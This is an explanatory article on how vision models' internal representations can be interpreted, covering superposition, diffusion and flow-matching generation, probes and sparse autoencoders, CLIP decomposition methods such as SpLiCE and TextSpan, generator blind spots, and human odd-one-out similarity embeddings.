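# Human-understandable visual embeddings and how internal representations change while vision models generate images

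## What an image looks like inside a model, and how it can be inspected

A vision model is a neural network that takes in or produces images. Inside the network, an image exists only as long lists of numbers, and interpretability research tries to describe those numbers in terms people understand. Vision models include encoders such as CLIP, which places pictures and captions in one shared space, and generators such as Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture over dozens of steps. In a generator, the numbers change at every step, so researchers can also study when each property of the picture forms.

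### Embeddings, activations and single coordinates

An *embedding* is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model uses to represent an image, a patch of an image or a text. Image search software finds similar pictures by comparing their embeddings. An *activation* is the vector that a given layer produces at a given position and, if the model generates images, at a given step. Many models divide the picture into square patches and keep one vector for each patch, called a *visual token*. A model with 12 layers and 256 patches therefore produces 3,072 activations for a single picture.

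Most embeddings can't be understood by reading such a vector one number at a time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix $M$, and multiply the weights that read the embedding by $M^{-1}$, every coordinate changes but the model's output stays exactly the same, so the model's behaviour gives us no reason to prefer the old coordinates to the new ones.

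Rotating a model's representation can destroy the match between concepts and coordinates without losing any information. Suppose a model stores "dog" along (1, 0) and "red" along (0, 1), so that each coordinate stands for one concept. Rotating everything by 45 degrees moves "dog" to (0.71, 0.71) and "red" to (−0.71, 0.71). A red dog, the sum of the two, lands on (0, 1.41). Its first coordinate is zero, the same as for a picture with neither a dog nor anything red in it. The two directions are still at right angles, but neither lines up with a single coordinate.

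Some layers apply a function to each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Rotating the vector beforehand changes the result, so the choice of coordinates matters in these layers. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for such coordinates. Some neurons match a single concept, while others are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image classifier, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

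### Superposition

The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these directions to store more concepts, but then the presence of one concept slightly changes the readings for concepts whose directions overlap with its own. This interference is low if concepts are sparse, meaning that any one picture contains few of them.

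Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced the effect by training a small network to compress five artificial inputs of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. With dense inputs, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each input was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

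Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a smaller case to show why this works and how it fails. Three directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each represents a concept. If only one concept is present, at strength $t$, then reading along its own direction gives $t$, and reading along either of the others gives $-t/2$. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so recovery is exact. But if all three concepts are present at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and no method can distinguish an image with all three concepts from one with none.

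Researchers dispute whether real networks work like this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image classifier behind many of the field's early examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but Cammarata counts 99–100% of them as easy to interpret after changes to the architecture, with model size and training data held fixed. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, but results on language models are consistent with it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the learned dictionaries researchers had used instead. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes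 two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

All of this applies to neurons, whose coordinates have a special status. The coordinates of an embedding don't have that status, and neither do those of the *residual stream*, the running sum that a transformer passes from block to block. The matrix argument still holds for both, and researchers have to find the directions whichever side is right about superposition.

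### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the generators that researchers have inspected in this way are diffusion models. The version set out by Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, begins by spoiling training images. Take a clean image $x_0$, draw random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

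Here $t$ is the noise level, from 0 (clean) to 1,000 (almost pure noise), and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 on a fixed schedule. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.28 at $t = 500$, and the noise has a weight of about 0.96. At $t = 1{,}000$, the image's weight is about 0.006.

A network $\epsilon_\theta$, the denoiser, then learns to recover the noise from the mixture. Training minimises the squared error

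$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

over random images, noise levels and noise draws. One set of weights serves all levels, and the network receives $t$ as an input.

Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, so the earliest denoising steps are the noisiest ones and have the largest $t$. At each step the denoiser estimates the noise, and rearranging the mixing formula turns that estimate into a *predicted clean image*:

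$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The sampler moves part of the way from $x_t$ towards $\hat x_0$, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced DDIM, a sampler that needs no change in training and produces good images 10 to 50 times faster. It can also run without fresh noise, so that the starting noise determines the result. Interpretability experiments commonly use 50 DDIM steps.

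The predicted clean image lets one watch a picture form, but it is blurry early in generation. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Under a squared-error loss, the best possible prediction is the average of all the clean images that could have led to $x_t$. Near the start, almost any image could have, so the average is a blur. It sharpens as the noise falls, with large structures appearing before fine detail. A blurry output does not show whether activations inside the denoiser already hold something more definite.

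Adding and removing noise directly on pixels takes a lot of computation, so latent diffusion models first compress the image with a separate encoder. They add and remove noise on the compressed version, called the *latent image*, then use a decoder to turn the finished latent image back into pixels. *Why Flow Matching is Particle Swarm Optimization?* (2025) calls Stable Diffusion the most prominent open-source model of this type.

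The prompt enters through a text encoder, which turns it into a series of vectors, roughly one per word. *Cross-attention* layers in the denoiser let each position in the image draw on those vectors, with a weight for every pairing of position and word. On its own this often follows the prompt too loosely, so most systems add *classifier-free guidance*. At every step they run the denoiser twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerate the difference:

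$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) + \omega\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

If the noise estimate for some point is 0.3 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, a guidance scale $\omega$ of 6 gives 0.9. Setting $\omega$ to 0 switches guidance off. With guidance on, each denoising step produces two sets of activations, one with the prompt and one without, and it matters which set an inspection method reads.

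The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a U-Net, as in Ho and colleagues' model. Its down blocks shrink the grid of positions, a middle block works at the coarsest resolution, and up blocks enlarge the grid again. A diffusion transformer instead cuts the latent image into patches, turns each into a visual token, and passes the tokens through a stack of similar blocks at one resolution. An activation from the middle of a U-Net thus covers a large area of the picture, while a token in a diffusion transformer keeps its place on the grid from the first block to the last. Flow matching changes what the network learns to predict, and it works with either design. *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) defines the mixture as a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,z$, where $z$ is the noise and $t$ is between 0 and 1, and the network predicts the velocity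 $v = z - x_0$. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) treats diffusion and flow matching as one family and attributes the practical gain to straighter paths from noise to image. The clean image can still be predicted, as $\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,\hat v$, and it is still blurry early on because $\hat v$ is again an average.

### Probing, attribution and decomposition

A *probe* is a small model, often linear, that researchers train to predict a known property from activations. They might collect activations for several thousand pictures, label each picture "dog" or "no dog", fit the probe on some and test it on the rest. A high score shows that the activations carry the information, but it can also mean that the probe learned the task by itself. *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks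 as a check. If a probe does just as well on a meaningless task, its score shows little about the activations.

Low scores can also mislead. Shi and colleagues consider two concepts that share a single number, which one concept raises and the other lowers. If each concept occurs in 5% of pictures, a probe with a ReLU recovers about 95% of either concept's variance, while the best linear probe recovers only 50%, however rare the concepts become.

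Much of this work builds on two older methods. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) compares the image regions where a single unit of a vision network is active with regions that people have labelled, and names the unit after the best match. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV; Kim et al., 2018) represents a concept as a direction in the network's activations instead of relying on single units. It trains a linear classifier to separate activations for pictures of the concept from activations for random pictures, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, on the concept's side. It then measures how sensitive a class score, such as the score for "zebra", is to a small move in that direction.

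*Attribution* estimates how much each part of the input or network contributed to an output. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affected a classification, which researchers estimate from gradients or by covering parts of the picture. Covering part of the picture is an experiment on the input, so it does not identify which activations carried the effect. In a diffusion model, the cross-attention weights give a map for each word of the prompt, showing where the network could use that word's vector. The image may still not depend on the vector, because later layers can ignore that information.

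*Decomposition* splits an activation into parts without labels. The standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, give the form that they apply to Stable Diffusion. For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers,

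$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x-b))\bigr), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

The encoder computes a strength for each of $n_f$ dictionary entries, with $n_f$ much larger than $d$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one entry's direction, and the decoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by its strength. A *feature* is one dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength on a given input. Training adjusts $W_{enc}$, $W_{dec}$ and $b$ to minimise the reconstruction loss $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$, averaged over a large collection of activations. Instead of TopK, earlier SAEs added a penalty on the sum of the strengths to the loss, which controls sparsity less precisely.

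A dictionary with three entries shows what sparsity does. The entries are (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "red" and (0.6, 0.8) for "Irish setter", a breed of red dog. The activation (3, 4) can be described exactly as 3 units of "dog" plus 4 of "red", or as 5 units of "Irish setter", since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). If the encoder scores each entry by its overlap with the activation, with $b$ at zero, the scores are 3, 4 and 5. With $k = 1$, TopK keeps only "Irish setter" at strength 5, and the loss is zero. With $k = 2$, it also keeps "red" at strength 4, so the reconstruction is (3, 8) and the squared error is 16. This error again comes from interference between overlapping directions. It is one reason to give the encoder its own weights, which training can adjust to reduce the error.

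The arithmetic does not show which description the network itself uses. An SAE learns the shorter one because its training rewards short descriptions, but later layers may well use "dog" and "red" separately. Good evaluation scores do not show that an SAE has found the network's own description either. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations.

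So all three methods can find something real in the activations that has no influence on the picture. To show influence, researchers need an *intervention*, a deliberate change made to see whether the output changes as predicted. For a feature with direction $f$, they replace the activation $x$ with $x + \beta f$, keep the starting noise the same, and compare the result with the image generated without the change. A change of equal size in a random direction is a sensible control, because any large enough disturbance alters the picture in some way. Using an intervention to change the image in a chosen way is called *steering*. If an intervention has no effect in a diffusion model, the direction may be irrelevant, or the change may have been made after *commitment*, the point beyond which that intervention can no longer change the property in question.

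Shi and colleagues grade claims about a concept on six levels:

1. The activations carry some information about it.
2. A stated type of decoder can read it back accurately.
3. The method has recovered the direction itself.
4. The model behaves as before when its activations give way to their reconstructions.
5. An intervention on the concept changes behaviour through the claimed route.
6. The account predicts the outcomes of changes that nobody used in fitting it.

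Reaching a higher level does not imply reaching the lower ones. For example, an SAE can reach level 4 without finding the network's own directions. A successful probe alone supports only the first two levels.

### What "human-understandable" can mean

Dang and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in human-understandable terms", which can mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, people can look at the pictures that activate a feature most strongly and agree on a name for it, such as "dog". But the name may fit little beyond those pictures. A feature called "dog" might respond to wet noses and fail to activate for most dogs seen from behind.

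A harder test is whether someone can predict which new inputs will activate a feature, given only its name or a short description. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this test on neurons in a language model. Given a written description of a neuron, another language model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Because the judge was a model, the result is only indirect evidence about how well people would do.

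In the remaining sense, an embedding is human-understandable if pictures that people find similar lie close together in it. An embedding can have this property without having nameable coordinates, and vice versa. The 45-degree rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the rotated embedding agrees with human judgements of similarity exactly as well as before, even though its coordinates no longer have names. Conversely, if every coordinate has a good name, stretching the one for background colour tenfold leaves all the names accurate, but a dog on snow may now lie closer to a car on snow than to the same dog on grass.

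## Writing CLIP's image embeddings as short lists of named concepts

An image embedding is easiest to describe in words when the same model also embeds text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of the same length (512 numbers in a common version). OpenAI trained it on images paired with captions.

For each batch of $N$ pairs, CLIP scales every embedding to length 1. The dot product of two embeddings is then their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ for its caption, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the image half of the loss as

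$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The other half of the loss swaps the roles of images and captions. The loss falls as each image becomes more similar to its own caption than to the others in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ ends up at 1/100, so if the right caption's similarity to the image is only 0.05 higher than a wrong one's, its term in the sum is $e^5$, or about 148, times as large.

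This training lets researchers label an image vector with text. To classify a picture, CLIP embeds sentences such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a car", then picks the sentence whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled examples. Even so, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark. Researchers can compare any other vector in the shared space with text in the same way, including part of an image's embedding.

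### The modality gap

The loss rewards correct rankings, and an image and its caption can rank each other first without being close together. If we add one fixed vector to every caption embedding and don't rescale the results to unit length, an image's similarity to every caption changes by the same amount, so the half of the loss that ranks captions for each image doesn't change.

In practice, images and texts occupy separate regions of the space, a separation called the *modality gap*. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 image–caption pairs with CLIP and found the centres of the two groups 0.82 apart, on a sphere of radius 1. They traced the gap to the start of training, when the two encoders have different random weights and each maps all its inputs into a different narrow cone. Training then preserves the separation.

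That explanation has not held up well. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) reports that the gap emerges even when training starts without one, and that only a few embedding dimensions drive it. Other researchers attribute it to the temperature, mismatched pairs or too little training. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), nobody had a mechanistic account of how the gap arises as of July 2026.

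The gap is mostly harmless for classification, but it prevents us from building an image embedding as a sum of word embeddings with positive weights. Take two images, a dog at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and a car at (0, 0.8, 0.6), and two words, "dog" at (0.8, 0, −0.6) and "car" at (0, 0.8, −0.6). The dog picture has a similarity of 0.28 with "dog" and −0.36 with "car", so CLIP classifies it correctly. But both words have a negative third coordinate, so no such sum can equal either image, whose third coordinate is positive. If we subtract the average image from each image and the average word from each word, the dog picture and "dog" both become (0.4, −0.4, 0).

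This subtraction, called mean-centring, is the usual correction. Its effect on other tasks is less clear. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two studies in which narrowing the gap after training could lower performance. *Fill the Gap* (Role, Meyer and Amblard, 2025) reports that more elaborate corrections improved performance on tasks such as retrieval.

### SpLiCE

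Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, turned CLIP's image embeddings into weighted word lists without training anything new. The method has four steps:

1. Build a dictionary from the captions of LAION-400m, a web dataset on which many CLIP versions trained. It holds the 10,000 most frequent single words and 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases, after removal of sexual or otherwise unsafe material and of near-duplicates (cosine similarity above 0.9).
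2. Embed each entry with the text encoder, subtract the average entry and rescale to length 1. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $C$.
3. Embed the image, subtract the average image embedding, estimated on the photo dataset MSCOCO, and rescale. Call the result $z$.
4. Find the non-negative weights $w$ that minimise

$$\lVert Cw - z\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes the difference between the weighted sum of the word vectors and the image embedding, and the second penalizes the total weight. If the word vectors were all at right angles to each other, each weight would be the word's overlap with the image minus $\lambda$, or zero if that was negative. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, a word with an overlap of 0.4 would get a weight of 0.15, and a word with an overlap of 0.2 would drop out. In practice the word vectors overlap, so a solver has to choose all the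 weights together. Values of $\lambda$ around 0.2 to 0.3 usually left 5 to 20 words. To turn a list back into an embedding, the researchers added the average image embedding to $Cw$ and rescaled the result.

The method uses no negative weights because "minus tiger" means nothing to a reader. CLIP also handles negation badly. Before centring, the embeddings of a word and of the same word with "not" in front had an average similarity of 0.87.

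When each image's embedding was written as 20 to 35 words, zero-shot accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.86 on Caltech101, from 0.67 to 0.66 on SUN397 and from 0.92 to 0.83 on VOC 2007, and stayed at 0.96 on STL10. With 512 words, accuracy matched CLIP's 0.552 on ImageNet, but a list that long is no easier to read than the 512 numbers it replaces.

The rebuilt vectors matched the originals poorly, with cosine similarity often no better than with a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to non-semantic "noise" in CLIP's embeddings, which words shouldn't be expected to capture. But noise can't explain all of it, because the lists also left out some semantic information. Many ImageNet classes are animal species with names like "red-breasted merganser", and adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy considerably.

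The lists were useful for finding problems in datasets. In the "woman" class of CIFAR100, a set of small labelled pictures, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts, and the researchers then found that at least 70 of the 600 images showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. The researchers could also edit the lists. On photos of celebrities, setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero cut zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. This shows that those two concepts carry much of the information about glasses in the embedding rebuilt from the list, but it doesn't show how CLIP itself represents glasses, because CLIP's encoder never computes the list.

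### Splitting the embedding by attention head and image patch

A year earlier, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, had started from the inside of the network. They studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer. Each attention layer in it has several *heads*, which gather information from the visual tokens with separate weights. Because every layer adds its output to a running sum, the final embedding is itself a sum, apart from a normalisation step that the researchers handled separately. The attention layers contribute

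$$\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}$$

where $c_{i,l,h}$ is what head $h$ of layer $l$ adds from patch $i$. Every one of these terms lies in the space that CLIP shares with text. Summing over patches gives the contribution of a head, and summing over layers and heads gives that of a patch.

First they replaced terms with their averages over ImageNet to find which ones matter. In the ViT-L-14 version, doing this to all the blocks between attention layers lowered accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Only the last four attention layers had a large direct effect.

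An algorithm called TextSpan labels the heads in those four layers. It starts with 3,498 image descriptions generated by ChatGPT and measures how strongly each one aligns with a head's output on many images. It picks the description whose alignment varies most from image to image, removes that description's direction from the head's outputs and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats. With 60 descriptions per head and everything else replaced by averages, accuracy was still 72.77%.

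Some attention heads specialised. The top descriptions for one were all about colour, for another about the number of objects, and for a third about places ("Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea"). Splitting the image embedding by patch gave a heatmap for any phrase. In one head, the contribution along the direction "Photo taken in Paris, France" came mainly from the patches showing the Eiffel Tower.

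An intervention also supported the head labels. In the Waterbirds dataset, models tend to misclassify water birds on land backgrounds and land birds on water. The researchers chose the heads whose descriptions concerned location and replaced their contributions with averages. In ViT-L-14, this raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of images from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same with ten random heads reached 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so the labels clearly helped, but a sizable part of the gain didn't depend on them. In the largest model, the procedure raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

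Not every head had a clear role, and the analysis covered only what heads write directly into the embedding, not their influence on later layers. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extended the approach to other vision transformers. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) points out that CLIP has far more concepts than heads, so each head must encode several. It splits the embedding into contributions from neuron-head pairs instead.

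### What a fixed list of words can miss

SpLiCE and TextSpan can only return text that is already in their pools. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) finds directions in CLIP's weights that encode nudity and violence, and notes that no method can identify them unless its pool contains such concepts. SpLiCE's filtering step removed much of that vocabulary from its dictionary, so its lists may leave out nudity or violence that an embedding encodes.

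When the right word is missing from the vocabulary, the regression uses related words instead. For ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, SpLiCE gave "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Bhalla and colleagues consider this a perfect description, and it is a good one for someone who knows the breed, but a reader who saw only the list might expect a poodle in the picture. For the class "kimono", the seventh most common concept was "doll", although every picture showed a real person. The researchers blame a bias in CLIP or its training captions, but it's impossible to tell from a word list whether the cause is such a bias or a side effect of the regression.

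In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that noise also produces components that seem interpretable, so a sensible-looking list of concepts doesn't show that the embeddings have real structure. Their test for structure rotates each embedding at random. This should make no statistical difference if the set has no structure, but it destroys any preferred directions. The test found preferred directions in CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photos but not in its embeddings of white-noise images (p-values of 0.62 and 0.81 on two measures). The data can therefore give a reason to prefer one set of coordinates, even though the model's weights may not. Zhao and colleagues then rotate the main directions of the data so that each image can be described with as few of them as possible. This search doesn't need a fixed vocabulary, but they still name the resulting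 directions with Gandelsman and colleagues' descriptions.

A model's decisions may not depend on the concepts listed for an image, even when the list is accurate. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a classifier on CLIP's similarity scores for a set of concepts. The classifier did better with those scores than with the true concepts for each picture, which implies that it was using scores for irrelevant concepts. An explanation that named only the relevant concepts would have seemed plausible but misrepresented how the classifier made its decisions.

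Researchers still use SpLiCE. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) applies it to text embeddings to see which concepts shift when training tunes CLIP's prompts, but doesn't confirm the reading with an intervention. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues present the newest successor, GRACE, in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026). They object that SpLiCE fits each image in isolation and requires an exact reconstruction, which the modality gap makes impossible. GRACE still uses a fixed vocabulary, but it trains a small network to weight the words for all images, with a loss that encourages similar images to stay similar after the translation. The team reports a 10.6% improvement in agreement with human perception on one benchmark.

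### Features learned first and named afterwards

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn the directions from the embeddings first and name them afterward. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trained SAEs on CLIP's image embeddings and named each feature with the best match among 20,000 common English words. Because naming comes after training, the vocabulary limits only the names and not which features the method can find.

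Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough study of such dictionaries in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. They trained SAEs on four models: CLIP, the related encoders SigLIP and SigLIP2, and AIMv2, which learned by predicting image patches and text in sequence. For each model, they used 600,000 embeddings of pictures and captions from the COCO dataset. They gave every feature a *modality score*, which is its average strength on images divided by the sum of its average strengths on images and on text. A feature that responds only to images scores 1, one that responds only to text scores 0, and one that responds equally to both scores 0.5.

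Almost all features were active mainly for either images or text. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. When the researchers weighted features by how strongly they were active, hardly any of the weight was in the middle. This is odd for models built to match images with text. Many of the features' directions were nearly useless for telling images from text, which suggests that the features don't merely record which encoder an embedding came from.

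The SAE is part of the reason some features seem to respond to only one modality. Suppose a picture of a surfboard scores 1.1 on some direction, its caption scores 0.9, and the SAE only keeps scores above 1. The SAE will record the feature for the picture and drop it for the caption, although the two embeddings hardly differ along that direction. If images usually score slightly higher than captions, the feature will look like a pure image feature. CLIP's own representation may therefore be much less divided by modality than the SAE's output.

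To find out which image features belong with which text features, the researchers defined a *BridgeScore* for every pair:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\bigr]\times\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

The first factor is the average product of feature $i$'s strength on an image and feature $j$'s strength on the matching caption. The second is the cosine similarity of their directions. If an image feature has strength 2 and a text feature has strength 3 on the same tenth of image-caption pairs, and both are inactive on the rest, the first factor is 0.6. With a cosine of 0.5, the score is 0.3. High scores linked an image feature for surfboards to a cluster of related text features. The researchers think the models connect images and text through these bridges. The score only measures co-occurrence and geometry, so a high value doesn't prove that the model's matching depends on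 that pair of features.

They also checked whether training from different random starting values produces the same features. Across five SAEs trained on SigLIP2, each with 4,096 features, the average similarity after the best possible pairing of features was only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. But 512 of the features accounted for about 99% of all activity, and the average similarity among those was 0.92. Common features such as "red" or "two women" appeared in every run. Rare ones such as "yaks" made sense to human readers but often did not reappear.

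Later papers try to fix the separation of image and text features, which they call the "split-dictionary" problem. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs so that a picture and its caption activate similar features. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains CLIP itself to produce sparse embeddings, without a separate autoencoder. These embeddings keep most of CLIP's performance and work for both images and text.

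### Blind spots of image generators

A dictionary of visual features can also be used to measure other models. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) used one to look for things that image generators produce too rarely or too often. They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, the web collection the generators had trained on, and used the captions to generate new pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. Then they embedded the real and generated pictures with DINOv2, an image encoder that learns without captions, and passed the embeddings through an SAE with 32,000 features. To make the dictionary more stable, they required each of its directions to be a weighted average of real embeddings.

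For each feature $k$ they compared its average strength in the two sets:

$$\delta(k) = \sigma\bigl(\text{mean}_{\text{generated}} - \text{mean}_{\text{real}}\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1 and maps zero to 0.5, so a score of 0.5 means no difference. They called a feature suppressed if it scored below 0.1 and exaggerated if it scored above 0.9. Both thresholds correspond to a difference of about 2.2 in average strength. The measure can't distinguish a feature that appears in fewer pictures from one that appears equally often but more weakly.

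All four generators tended to leave things out. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar blind spots (a correlation of 0.82), but their correlations with PixArt and Kandinsky were only 0.41 and 0.46. The clearest shared failure was plain white space on documents, which none of the four produced even when the caption asked for it. Bird feeders and DVDs were also among the suppressed concepts, and only Kandinsky failed to draw a pan. The generators also exaggerated some concepts, including palm trees and wooden backgrounds. All four put heavy, almost black shadows under animals, while shadows in real photos vary much more.

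Some of these gaps may come from the captions, because web captions leave out most of what a picture shows. A generator may omit a bird feeder, for example, because the caption didn't mention one. The white documents are stronger evidence because the caption did mention the white background. The comparison also misses any concept that DINOv2 and the SAE represent poorly.

Rare features tended to show larger discrepancies than common ones, which suggests that many blind spots reflect how rare a concept is in the data. Bohacek and colleagues also compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version further trained on human preferences. The preference-trained version produced images whose features were closer to those of the real images, and the differences varied less from image to image.

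## Embedding dimensions learned from odd-one-out judgements

With SpLiCE and sparse autoencoders, researchers start from a model's vectors and then look for words that fit them. Cognitive scientists have instead collected people's judgements of how similar things are and fitted an embedding that predicts those judgements, without looking inside any model. If this works, objects that people find similar lie close together in the embedding, and people may also be able to name its dimensions.

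In the *odd-one-out task*, people see photographs of three objects and pick the one least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. Often there is no right answer. *From fluffy to valuable* (2020), a summary from MPI CBS, the Max Planck institute behind much of this research, gives the example of a koala, a doormat and a pretzel. Some people might pick the koala as the only living thing, others the pretzel as the only food, and others the doormat because it is inorganic. Over many trials, the choices reveal which properties people use to compare objects.

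### From choices to dimensions

Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, set out the standard model, Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE). Each object $i$ has a vector $x_i$, and the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their vectors. For a triplet $i, j, k$, the chance that someone judges $i$ and $j$ most alike is

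$$p(i,j) = \frac{\exp(x_i\cdot x_j)}{\exp(x_i\cdot x_j)+\exp(x_i\cdot x_k)+\exp(x_j\cdot x_k)}$$

Suppose the dimensions are "animal", "fluffy" and "brown". A brown dog and a brown bear are each represented as (1, 1, 1), and a pretzel as (0, 0, 1). The dot product is 3 for the dog and the bear, and 1 for each of the other pairs. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e$ about 2.7, the chance that people pair the dog with the bear is 20.1 / 25.5, or about 0.79. Without the "animal" dimension, the dot products would be 2, 1 and 1, and the chance would fall to 0.58. Without "brown", they would be 2, 0 and 0, and the chance would still be 0.79, because all three objects are equally brown.

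Fitting adjusts all the vectors together to minimise

$$-\sum_{s}\log p_s + \lambda\sum_{i,f} x_{if}, \qquad x_{if}\ge 0$$

where $p_s$ is the probability that the model gives to the choice someone actually made on trial $s$, and $x_{if}$ is the value of object $i$ on dimension $f$. Because no value can be negative, a dimension can add to the similarity of two objects but never subtract from it, so we can read a value as how much of some property an object has. As in SpLiCE, the penalty weighted by $\lambda$ pushes small values to zero. Here it also shrinks whole dimensions that the data don't support, and the researchers then discard them.

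Without these two constraints, any rotation of the coordinates would fit the choices equally well. With them, Zheng and colleagues got similar dimensions from different random starting values. Their runs ended with 47 to 50 dimensions, and on average about 39 dimensions matched between two runs with a correlation of at least 0.8.

### The THINGS dimensions

The main collection of judgements uses THINGS, a database of pictures of 1,854 nameable objects, which form more than a billion possible triplets. Hebart and colleagues published the best-known embedding in 2020, using 1.46 million responses from nearly 5,500 people, or 0.14% of the possible triplets. According to *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020), a commentary on their paper, the model started with 90 dimensions and kept 49. Most of them were easy to name, and people agreed on names such as "food-related" and "red". Hebart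 and colleagues also asked people to place objects along a dimension after seeing only pictures that scored high or low on it. Those ratings predicted how similar people would find pairs of objects, so participants had evidently understood the dimensions well enough to apply them to new cases.

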